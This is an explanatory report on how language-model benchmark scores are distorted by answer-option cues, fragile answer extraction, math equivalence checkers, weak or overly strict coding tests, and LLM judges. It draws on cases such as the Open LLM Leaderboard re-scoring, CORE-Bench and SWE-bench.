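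Shuffling the options also moved Yi-6b from third to ninth. But that experiment covered only three of MMLU's 57 subjects, and many of the models scored within a point or two of each other on them, so chance probably accounts for some of the movement. Alzahrani and colleagues also shuffled the options on the full test, this time keeping each option's letter attached to it. In their scores, only three of the 55 pairs of models changed order, and no model moved more than two places. Small changes to the prompt's wording also had little effect on the order.

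### A scoring path that broke

A scoring method that works with one prompt can fail with another. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. Written answers scored 77.2% without worked examples and 75.2% with five. Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters gave 75.8% after a plain prompt with five examples, but 21.1% after the model's chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the reply.

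The harness was designed for replies that start with the answer letter. With the chat template, replies did not reliably start that way, so the harness read the letter probabilities in the wrong place, and the score was below the 25% expected from guessing.

Scores from letter probabilities read after a chat template were lower than scores from written answers by 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Verma did not isolate the reason, but suggests differences in the models' chat templates, how they split text into tokens, and their later training. A leaderboard that scored every model from letter probabilities after a chat template would rank them badly wrong. Mistral-7B scored 51% on MMLU in another of Verma's experiments, so even after losing 1.6 points it would beat Qwen3-14B by about 28 points.

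Anyone who saw a score of 21.1% on a four-option test would suspect a fault, because guessing would average 25%. The 12.6-point gap for Llama-3.1-8B is more likely to mislead, because readers could mistake the lower score for the real result of a weaker model.

Worked examples can also affect scores. When Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, its score on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. This result comes from one model, and the size of the effect in other models is unknown. Alzahrani and colleagues, however, found that even replacing the examples with trivial ones barely changed the ranking of their 11 models.

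### What the options give away

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On held-out questions, it scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder, but GPT-4-Turbo wrote its additional wrong options, which seem easier to tell apart from the correct one.

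One MMLU-Pro question asks for a change in entropy. Nine of its ten options are numbers followed by "J/K", and the correct option is a bare "0". In a biology question, the correct option lists six cell components and is much longer than the other options.

These results show that the answer options contain cues, but not that models use those cues when they can also read the question. Before it was trained to exploit the cues, the same Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

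Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from seeing the options. They take the multiple-choice score and subtract what the model would get from its free-answer ability plus random guessing:

*E* = *A*(options) − [*A*(free) + (1 − *A*(free))/*k*].

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly without options should score 70% with four options by guessing on the rest. If it scores 82%, *E* is 12 points. Across 27 models and 15 tests, large models that could see the options while reasoning tended to score much higher than their free answers would predict. When models reasoned before seeing the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-answer performance. This second result is most reliable for models without built-in reasoning, because a reasoning model can reason again once it sees the options.

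Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct", and made that the right answer in one out of *k* questions. This made elimination riskier and reduced the advantage. Harder wrong options did not reliably reduce it. A weakness of their measure is that a rule-based program graded the free answers, and every correct answer it failed to recognize would increase *E* just as a real shortcut would.

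### Comparing both formats with careful grading

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as a replacement for multiple choice. The tested model answers without seeing options, and a judge model compares its answer with the reference answer. To test this, they first used the hardest competition problems in MATH, whose answers a program can check reliably. They treated the program's grades of Qwen2.5-7B's free answers as correct and measured how well other methods agreed with them, question by question. Their measure, Scott's π, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

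| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Free answer, DeepSeek v3 compares it with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Free answer, Qwen3-1.7B compares it with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| Free answer, DeepSeek v3 judges it without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model marks each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

The gap between 0.97 and 0.26 makes multiple choice look worse than it is, because the first three methods grade the same free answers that the program graded, while the other three require the model to answer the question again in another format. Even two sets of free answers from the same model would not agree perfectly. But chance variation alone would produce errors in both directions, and in 85% of the disagreements for ordinary multiple choice, the model picked the correct option but gave a wrong free answer.

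Similar averages in the table can also mislead. Marking each option separately gave Qwen2.5-7B about 50% and answer matching gave it 52%, but the two methods often disagreed about which questions it got right.

People had to grade the answers written in ordinary language. Two of the researchers, using web searches and calculators, compared free answers from GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B with the reference answers, covering 800 responses on MMLU-Pro and 792 on GPQA-Diamond. They kept only the questions that had a single correct answer and that both considered specific enough to answer without options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Recent models that compared answers with the reference agreed with the human graders about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Multiple-choice results matched the human grades much less closely.

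The ranking of 17 models changed too. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro when they had to write free answers, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Some of these changes were statistically significant. Using a different model to compare the answers did not significantly change the order, so the change of format is the more likely cause.

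The new ranking covers a slightly different mix of subjects from the old test. It leaves out many questions on law, psychology and history because questions in these subjects often can't be answered without the answer options.

### When the order holds, and when the gap is hard to read

Asking for free answers instead of offering options doesn't always change how models rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on one day's news questions in both formats, with 850 paired results. Accuracy was lower on free answers, by 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, 13% for Grok 4 and 22% for GPT-4o-mini. The ranking was the same in both formats with each of three judge models. The options helped the weaker models more, which narrowed the gaps between models. However, six models with widely spread scores are less likely to swap places than 17 models with many close scores.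 The questions also tested knowledge of the news more than reasoning.

The gap between multiple-choice and free-answer scores depends partly on the grader. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of tests about videos, a judge model rates each free answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers choose the minimum rating that counts as correct. Raising that minimum puts free answers further behind multiple choice. The judge uses the text of the correct option as the reference answer, so a model that describes the right event in different words can lose credit. The study can't show how much of the gap this explains.

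Epstein (2026) met the same difficulty in *AusClinBench* when changing a test in the opposite direction. Models answer questions about Australian clinical rules, first without help and then with the relevant rule supplied. A question answered wrongly both times counts as a reasoning failure. Answers had to match the reference exactly, and inspection showed that many of the failures were correct answers in different words, such as "the entire limb" instead of "entire_limb".

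Epstein added a list of options to nine of these free-answer questions and reran 25 models on them. Reasoning failures fell from 107 to 16. A program that ignored capitals, underscores, dashes and leading articles accepted 25 of the 107 answers, so those were clearly grading errors. Most of the others paraphrased the expected answer, which only a person could check. Epstein concludes that the data can't separate how much of the drop came from removing the penalty for wording and how much came from the easier task of recognizing an answer in a list.

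Random guessing can't explain the whole fall. The chance of guessing a converted answer was at most 25%, so even two independent guesses per question would account for fewer than half of the 107. It is harder to rule out that models recognized the correct answer when they saw it listed. On one question, accuracy without the rule rose from 0% to 96%, which could mean that almost every model already knew the answer or that the list made it obvious. Another question stayed at 0% even with options listed, so the lists did not make every question easy.

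Every model's overall score rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points after the change. Before the change, Gemini 3.8 Flash was statistically indistinguishable from all the more expensive models that scored higher. Afterward, the two leaders, GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra, were clearly ahead of it.

### Cues in a test of hazardous knowledge

WMDP-Bio is a set of 1,273 four-option questions on biology related to biological weapons. Researchers use it as a proxy for a model's dangerous knowledge, often to check whether a safeguard has removed that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. Three language models that saw the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%.

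All three models got the same 405 questions, nearly a third of the test, right without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues labeled these shortcut questions and the remaining 868 robust. They then tested models they had trained from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats.

| Score in % | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
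|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 52.79 | 73.33 | 43.20 |
| Strong filter | 39.91 | 49.14 | 34.68 |
| Weak filter | 41.16 | 56.79 | 33.87 |

Removing the shortcut questions lowers the unfiltered model's score by almost 10 points but hardly changes the estimate of how well filtering works. The strong filter removes a little under half of the model's margin over guessing with or without those questions. The two filters swap ranks, but the differences between them are too small to mean much.

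"Shortcut" may also be too strong a word for some of the 405 questions. If models answered them purely from cues like length, removing biology from the training data should barely change their scores, but the strong filter cut the score on these questions by 24 points. Some options probably give the answer away only to a model that knows enough biology to recognize a true statement.

O'Brien and colleagues also made a cloze version with 1,076 questions, leaving out those that only make sense with all the options in view. The filtered models scored close to chance on it. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful topics, did slightly worse than filtering on the cloze version but slightly better on the robust multiple-choice questions.

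A near-chance cloze score is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. In Alzahrani and colleagues' experiments, Yi-34b scored 24 points lower on MMLU with cloze scoring, even though the model itself was unchanged.

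## Deciding whether two answers are the same

After the extractor finds a free-form answer, the grader compares it with the reference answer. Fixed rules for this comparison range from exact match to running tests on code. They are cheaper than a judge model and always return the same result for the same text.

### From identical text to equal value

Each rule in the table gets some pairs of answers right and others wrong.

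| Rule | Gets right | Gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Rejects "17/9" for "7/9" | Rejects "1/2." for "1/2" |
| Clean-up of punctuation and units, then exact match | Accepts "1/2." for "1/2" | Accepts "5 m" for "5 cm" |
| Numerical tolerance of 0.01% | Accepts 0.33333 for 1/3 | Accepts 10,001 for 10,000 |
| Symbolic comparison | Accepts 2√2 for √8 | Accepts x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)² when the question asks for factors |
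| Test suite for code | Passes a correct fix that differs from the developers' own | Passes a fix that crashes on an input the tests leave out |

Exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects a right one that has a stray full stop. More elaborate checkers can have the same problem. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their value, for example by adding a full stop or a line break. Four widely used checkers then compared the rewritten answers with the originals. Because each pair has the same value, every rejection is an error, and the pairs don't need to be labelled.

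Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of them were configurations of Math-Verify, an open-source checker from Hugging Face. The default configuration accepted 79.9%, and 93% of its failures involved spaces or punctuation. For example, it accepted the fraction 1/2 written in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics, but rejected the same fraction with a full stop after it.

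A clean-up program from DeepSeek's mathematics models had the highest rate, 95.2%, even though it does no mathematics. Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle, which for this program exclude sets and unreduced fractions. The program rejected all 2,696 rewritten answers of those two kinds. Counting them as failures would lower its rate to about 87%, level with a checker that uses algebra. Xin warns that models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the rates don't show how much any model's score would change.

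Clean-up rules can also remove too much. A program that strips units will accept "5 cm" when the reference answer is "5", which is usually what the test's makers want. But if it strips units from both answers, it will also accept "5 m" when the reference answer is "5 cm".

A numerical tolerance allows for rounding. An absolute tolerance accepts any answer within a fixed distance of the reference answer *r*, while a relative one accepts any answer *x* for which

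|*x* − *r*| ≤ *ε* × |*r*|.

With *ε* = 0.01%, the allowed distance is 0.01 when *r* is 100 and 1 when *r* is 10,000. One of Xin's four checkers used this tolerance. Xin tested it on 1,287 whole numbers that were off by one. It rejected all of them when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when the reference answer was 10,000 or more. Its overall false acceptance rate on these numbers was 16%, but that average doesn't show that the checker is safe to use on a test with small answers and can't catch off-by-one errors on a test with large ones.

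Symbolic comparison uses computer algebra to decide whether two expressions are equal, usually by checking whether their difference simplifies to zero. SymPy, a free algebra library, is the usual tool. Simplification can be slow or fail, so some checkers substitute numbers. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a checker that evaluates both expressions at sampled values and compares the results within a tolerance. At *x* = 3, for example, (*x* − 1)² and *x*² − 2*x* + 1 both equal 4. As the paper notes, agreement at a few points doesn't prove that two expressions are equal. The expressions √(*x*²) and *x* agree at every positive number but differ at every negative one.

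Checking only whether two answers are mathematically equal can produce the wrong grade when a question requires a particular form. The expanded form above equals the factored one, but it doesn't answer a question that asks for factors. Likewise, 12/36 equals 1/3 but is not in simplest form.

Checkers can also fail to return any verdict. The algebra-based checker in Xin's test returned no verdict for 12.7% of the rewritten answers, including every set and every unreduced fraction, though it made no errors on the ones it could read. A harness that counts a missing verdict as incorrect would mark all of the unread answers wrong.

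One remedy is to combine checkers. *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open model for coding research, describes a grader that accepts an answer if either Math-Verify or a custom program accepts it. The custom program generates many equivalent forms of both answers and checks whether any match. Like the staged graders described earlier, this design rejects fewer correct answers but can accept more wrong ones.

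For mathematics, that is probably a good trade, because fixed rules mostly err by being too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, reports that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, it is correct at least 99% of the time, but that they reject 7–14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of correct answers. One audit in the review found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. That figure is a share of rejected responses, not of all correct responses, so it isn't comparable with the rejection rates above.

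Different versions or configurations of the same checker can grade an answer differently, so the checker's name doesn't always identify the rule. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the reference answer lists ten whole numbers, and a model gave the same ten split between two boxes, −2 to 2 and 10 to 14. The Math-Verify library rejected this answer, but a version of Math-Verify for the training software verl accepted it. Xin's two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers.

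### Re-scoring the Open LLM Leaderboard

In September 2024, SandInTheDunes asked the Open LLM Leaderboard's team about a large gap in mathematics scores between Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and its base version (*Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*). The team replied that the model gave good answers in the wrong format, and that it penalized this deliberately because users need models that can follow examples. SandInTheDunes objected that real users care about getting a correct answer. The team kept its rule at the time but replaced it five months later.

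The mathematics part of the leaderboard, MATH-Hard, consists of 1,324 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset. Each prompt included five worked examples, and a model had to end its response with the same wording they used: "Final answer is [answer]. I hope it is correct." The grader used SymPy to convert the answer into a mathematical expression, then compared that expression with the reference answer.

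Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at all three stages.

| Stage | Model's answer, or pair to compare | Old grader's result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's 1/9" | Found no answer |
| Extraction | A boxed 5, followed by "cars" | Found no answer |
| Parsing | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Read it as 0 |
| Parsing | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | Could not read it |
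| Parsing | 100% | Could not read it |
| Comparison | 1/3 and 0.333333 | Different |
| Comparison | k = 1 and 1 | Different |
| Comparison | {1} ∪ {1, 4} and {1, 4} | Different |

Hugging Face switched to Math-Verify and re-scored all 3,751 models submitted to the leaderboard. Models gained 4.66 points on average, or 61 more problems each, but scores for Qwen models more than doubled and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. Hugging Face attributes the DeepSeek gain to boxed answers, which the old grader could not extract, so that gain came from better extraction rather than better comparison.

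Comparison and parsing seem to have mattered more in algebra, where answers are often sets or matrices. Average scores rose by 8.27 points in algebra and 6.93 in prealgebra, and some models gained nearly 90 points on these subsets. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, with models derived from Qwen just below them.

On the overall leaderboard, which also includes other kinds of tests, some models rose 200 places or more, but the top four did not change. Two hundred places is only about a twentieth of the table's 3,751 entries, many of which probably have similar scores. The unchanged top four are weak evidence that the old grader ranked the best models well in mathematics, because the other tests reduce the effect of any error in the mathematics score.

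Hugging Face says Math-Verify completely fixed the listed problems. Xin's later results suggest that this was too optimistic for checkers in general, because Math-Verify still mishandled full stops and line breaks. Some of the newly accepted answers may also be wrong, such as 0.333333 for 1/3 when the question asks for an exact value. But such mistakes seem unlikely to explain why DeepSeek's scores almost tripled.

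### A gap of 20 points on the same responses

Two respected scorers can disagree badly even after the obvious extraction problem is fixed. In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), Zhou reports a gap of about 20 points between two scorers on the same MATH-500 responses from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The scorers were Math-Verify and an extended version of the scoring script that comes with DAPO-Math, a set of training problems.

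To find the cause, Zhou scored the same eight saved responses per problem under three rules. The first looks for "Answer:" near the end of the response and compares the text with the reference answer after clean-up. The second does the same but reads a boxed answer if there is no "Answer:" line. The third is Math-Verify, which uses its own extractor and compares answers symbolically. Zhou also included the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition whose answers are all whole numbers below 1,000.

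| Accuracy in % | "Answer:" line only, text comparison | Boxed answers too, text comparison | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55 | 78.15 | 96.35 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05 | 71.73 | 94.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00 | 73.33 | 75.83 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08 | 76.67 | 80.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 2.92 | 65.42 | 66.67 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 2.92 | 68.75 | 70.42 |

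The prompt asked for an "Answer:" line, but Qwen3 models had learned in training to box their answers and often left the line out. Accepting boxed answers raised Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 by 59.6 points. Switching to Math-Verify added another 18.2 points, which Zhou attributes to symbolic comparison. The text-based rules had rejected equivalent answers such as 0.5 for 1/2 and 2√2 for √8.

That last step changed the extractor as well as the comparison, so some of the 18.2 points could come from extraction. The AIME results suggest that few of them do. AIME answers are whole numbers, which have few alternative forms, so symbolic comparison has little to correct. A better extractor would still help there, but the switch to Math-Verify added only 1.3 to 3.3 points.

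The grading rule also changed which model scored higher. When only the "Answer:" line counted, Qwen3-14B led Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 by 16.5 points. When boxed answers also counted, Qwen3-14B trailed by 6.4 points, and under Math-Verify it trailed by 1.8.

Zhou also trained the models with CRISP, a method for shortening their reasoning. On MATH-500, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 66 points higher than the original under the first rule, 7.6 points higher under the second and 3.4 points lower under Math-Verify. Training had made the model follow the "Answer:" instruction more often and use plainer notation, such as 1/2 without typesetting commands, which is easier to match by comparing text.

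Math-Verify missed some plain-text answers because, without a box or LaTeX markup, its extractor recognizes only numbers and arithmetic expressions. It found nothing in "Answer: Evelyn", for example. Zhou added a second pass that puts the text after "Answer:" in a box and runs Math-Verify again. This raised the trained Qwen3-8B's score by 3.2 points and the original's by at most 0.7, reducing the apparent loss from training to less than a point. For Qwen3-14B, an apparent loss of 3.5 points became a gain of between 1 and 2. Zhou recommends using one rule for both models, which is necessary for a fair comparison but doesn't guarantee one.

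### CORE-Bench and the 80% line

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent (a model running in software that lets it use tools) can reproduce a scientific paper's results from the paper's code and data. In December 2025, Kapoor, one of the test's makers, announced that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 95%. The post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, describes two separate improvements.

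The first increase, from 42% to 78%, came from the model solving more tasks when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, instead of the makers' own CORE-Agent. Only the second, from 78% to 95%, came from correcting grades by hand. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports a single jump from 42% to 95% after bug fixes and a change of software, which could lead a reader to attribute 53 points to grading instead of 17.

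The grading fault came from a reasonable idea. The makers ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of another run 95% of the time. For three runs with mean *x̄* and standard deviation *s*, the usual formula is

*x̄* ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3), or about *x̄* ± 5*s*.

The interval allows for small differences between runs. But some papers' code gives exactly the same number every time, so *s* is zero, the interval shrinks to a single point, and any rounded answer is marked wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a grader that rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. The 0.01% tolerance that wrongly accepted 10,001 for 10,000 would have correctly accepted 96.12.

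Other tasks were underspecified, so the grader rejected answers based on valid interpretations. The makers checked Opus 4.5's responses on eight affected tasks and marked all of them correct. They removed a ninth task because its code needed a dataset that was no longer online. The percentages match 35 of 45 tasks before the correction and 42 of 44 after it, so one of the nine must already have counted as solved.

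Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was already first on the public *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, so the correction did not change the leader. The leaderboard lists Opus 4.5 at 77.78%, or 95.5% after manual validation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 second at 62.22%. Sonnet 4.5's score comes from automatic grading alone, and some of its failures may also be grading errors, so the difference between 95.5% and 62.22% probably overstates the real gap.

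The makers had built a second, private set of papers and planned to start using it when an agent passed 80%. The automatic score was 78%, but the corrected score was well above 80%, so they started using the new set and declared the old one solved.

### Why these faults appear late

A grader can wrongly reject an answer only when the model gets it right, so grading faults are harder to notice when models solve few tasks. When CORE-Bench was built, the best agent scored about 20%. An agent with that score would solve about nine of 44 tasks, and if eight tasks had faulty grading, it would lose credit on one or two of the nine. Those errors would be hard to spot among about 37 failures, nearly all of them real. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code failed only ten tasks under automatic grading, and eight of those were among the nine tasks with faults, so someone reading through its failures would very likely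 notice the problem.

Strong agents also solve tasks in ways the task makers didn't expect. Kapoor says that Opus 4.5 often used a correct but slightly different method, which the grader marked as incorrect. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose this flaw in the grading.

Anthropic infers from such cases that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard. It also reports that some tasks from METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that stopped at the stated score failed, while models that ignored the instruction could pass.

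### Code that passes the tests but doesn't work

Two correct programs can have almost no text in common, so coding tests run the program instead of comparing its text with a reference. SWE-bench uses real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The model writes a patch (a change to the project's code), and the benchmark runs tests that the developers wrote for their own fix. The patch counts as correct if it passes these tests and doesn't break anything that worked before.

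The developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so a wrong fix can pass them. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. A function for fitting curves had to handle missing data, and the original test removed values from both of the function's inputs. A patch by an IBM agent passed that test but stopped with an error when only one input had missing values.

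To find such cases, the researchers had GPT-4o write extra tests and ran them on the developers' fix and the agents' patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers reviewed the code. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests in two versions of the benchmark, SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark had wrongly accepted 345 patches, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified.

SWE-bench also accepted wrong patches because it misread test results, not only because its tests were weak. The program that extracts results from its log misread tests whose entries ran over two lines. In one case, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting the program exposed 79 wrong patches on Verified, and adding tests exposed 92, with a small overlap. Almost half of the false acceptances on Verified therefore involved a fault in extracting results, much like the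 faults in extracting answers on mathematics tests.

The corrections changed 18 of 44 places on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. On Verified, Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven patches and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%. Most of the other moves were small, and no agent on Lite moved more than three places.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a stricter follow-up, had larger effects. It used GPT-5 to write wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then to write new tests that would catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 previously accepted patches from the top 30 agents on Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

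| Tests applied to the same 30 agents | Accepted patches rejected | Agents that changed place | Spearman rank correlation with the old order |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 105 | 24 | 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS, without 53 tasks whose new tests were too strict | 1,683 | 25 | 0.86 |
| SWE-ABS, with those tests corrected | 2,184 | 30 | 0.82 |

The number of agents that changed place is a poor measure of how much a ranking changed. With UTBoost's tests, 24 of the 30 agents changed place, but the ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The two SWE-ABS rows show a larger but still moderate reordering.

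The middle row is there because the new tests were too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks, where they required details of the developers' own fix that a correct patch didn't need. Yu, Cao and colleagues found these tests by manual inspection and corrected them. The result also depends on which model writes the tests. On a sample of 50 tasks, tests written with GPT-5 lowered the agents' scores by 19.4 points on average, compared with 15.9 for tests written with the open model GLM-4.7. So 62.2% shouldn't be treated as the former leader's true score, but the evidence that the original tests were too weak is strong. Of 100 rejected patches the researchers examined, they classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

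OpenAI found that the original tests could also be too strict. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole benchmark, had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used another name failed.

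A model can pass such a test if it has memorized the original project. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. Overly strict tests can therefore favor models that were trained on more of the projects, even if those models are no better at programming.

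OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents, with a human making the final judgment, found them in 4.1%.

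The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests, memory of the original code and lucky guesses about hidden requirements could all contribute to those passes. In CORE-Bench, the grading faults had counted successes as failures, so correcting them could only raise the score. Correcting SWE-Bench Pro could raise or lower scores, and the size of the change would probably differ from model to model.

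### Answers that leave little to interpret

Looser matching makes little difference when answers have only one natural form. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) had five models extract information from 52 papers and scored the results at three levels of strictness. The strict level accepted only exact matches in meaning, the medium level also accepted answers with extra detail, and the lenient level also accepted answers with missing detail. They scored extracted items using F1, which combines the share of a model's items that are correct with the share of the correct items that it found.

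| Average score in % | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study populations matched with their location, sample size or both | 20.7 | 42.7 | 71.3 |
| Lists of countries and sample sizes | 78.3 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Final counts and averages from those lists | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| Final answers about variables and methods, mostly counts | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The scores for matched descriptions more than tripled between the strict and lenient levels, while the scores for final answers did not change. The final answers were stable partly because the researchers required exact agreement for them at every level. The lists are better evidence of stability, because the grader did apply looser rules to them and their score rose by only 2 points. The small gains from symbolic comparison on AIME fit the same pattern.

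This strictness is usually justified for a count. If ten papers cover seven countries and a model answers six, the answer is wrong under any reasonable rule for comparing numbers. But a count can depend on an earlier decision about which things are the same. The score of 2.3% covers tasks such as counting the distinct variables in a set of papers, where "body mass index" and "BMI" have to count as one. One annotator made many such decisions to produce the reference counts, and a model that made one of them differently would get a different total and no credit.

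## Language models as graders

Fixed rules accept only the answer forms that someone planned for, which is why exact match rejected "the entire limb" in Epstein's clinical test. A language model used as a judge can recognize such variants without a separate rule for each. But it also makes mistakes, and it may make more of them on one model's answers than on another's.

### What a judge receives and returns

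Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions in mathematics, physics and other sciences, has a typical judge prompt. The test's makers used it with o3-mini, an OpenAI model. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) adapted it for GPT-5 mini in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*. In their version, the judge receives the problem, the response and the reference answer, then fills in three fields:

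1. the final answer it finds in the response,
2. its reasoning about whether that answer matches the reference answer,
3. its verdict, correct or incorrect.

The original prompt also asks for a confidence score, but only the verdict counts toward the test score, as a 1 or a 0. The judge must treat the reference answer as correct, even if it could have worked out a different one.

On the earlier ball question, such a judge should find 7/9 in "the probability is 7/9, or roughly 0.778" and accept it, whether or not it is boxed. The judge therefore replaces both the extractor and the comparison step.

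Other prompts give the judge different material and instructions. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) graded answers about Indian financial regulation, and *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) graded answers to math problems from South Korea's college entrance exam.

| Judge prompt | Material in the prompt | Instructions on matching | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballon and colleagues | Problem, response, reference answer | Treat the reference answer as correct | Extracted answer, reasoning, verdict |
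| Pall | Question, response, reference answer | Accept other formatting, extra steps, paraphrases and rounding within 1%; reject a wrong number, threshold, date or entity | Verdict, then a one-sentence reason |
| Park and colleagues | Response, reference answer | Decide whether the two match | Verdict only |

Small differences between these prompts can change a grade. A prompt that allows a 1% error accepts 10,100 for 10,000, a tolerance a hundred times wider than the 0.01% in some mathematics checkers. If the prompt leaves out the problem, the judge can't determine whether the answer had to be a fraction in simplest form.

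The order in which a judge gives its reasoning and verdict may matter too. A language model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the verdict can justify it but not influence it. The order matters less for a judge that reasons in a hidden step before writing its output.

The judge also needs the whole text. Pall's software initially truncated questions to 600 characters, reference answers to 300 and responses to 500. Pall removed these limits and reran the judge on the 449 cases where the reference answer or the response had been truncated. The verdict changed in 52 of them, 19 times to correct and 33 times to incorrect.

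Some researchers run the judge several times and take the majority verdict, as Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) did in *BrokenMath*, a test that gives models false theorems to prove. Their judge sorts responses into four types by whether the model noticed the falsehood and how it dealt with it. On 240 responses that the researchers had labeled by hand, a single call to GPT-5 mini gave the right type 92.8% of the time, and a majority vote of five calls raised this to 95.0%. Voting can remove random errors but not those the judge makes every time.

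### Two judges on olympiad mathematics

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. Its makers trained a low-cost model, Omni-Judge, to grade the answers. Ballon and colleagues produced a corrected version, Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician on the team read every problem, and the team edited 647 of them, for example to restore missing information. They set aside 247 problems that ask for a proof or an estimate, involve an image, or are otherwise defective. That left 4,181 problems with an exact final answer.

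Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini both graded the same responses from five models to these problems. The table's last two columns give the change in score on the easiest and hardest quarters of the problems when GPT-5 mini replaces Omni-Judge.

| Model | Omni-Judge (%) | GPT-5 mini (%) | Change, easiest quarter | Change, hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.99 | 86.87 | +1.5 | −3.9 |
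| GPT-5 | 83.47 | 84.53 | +2.3 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.43 | 89.93 | +3.3 | +12.0 |
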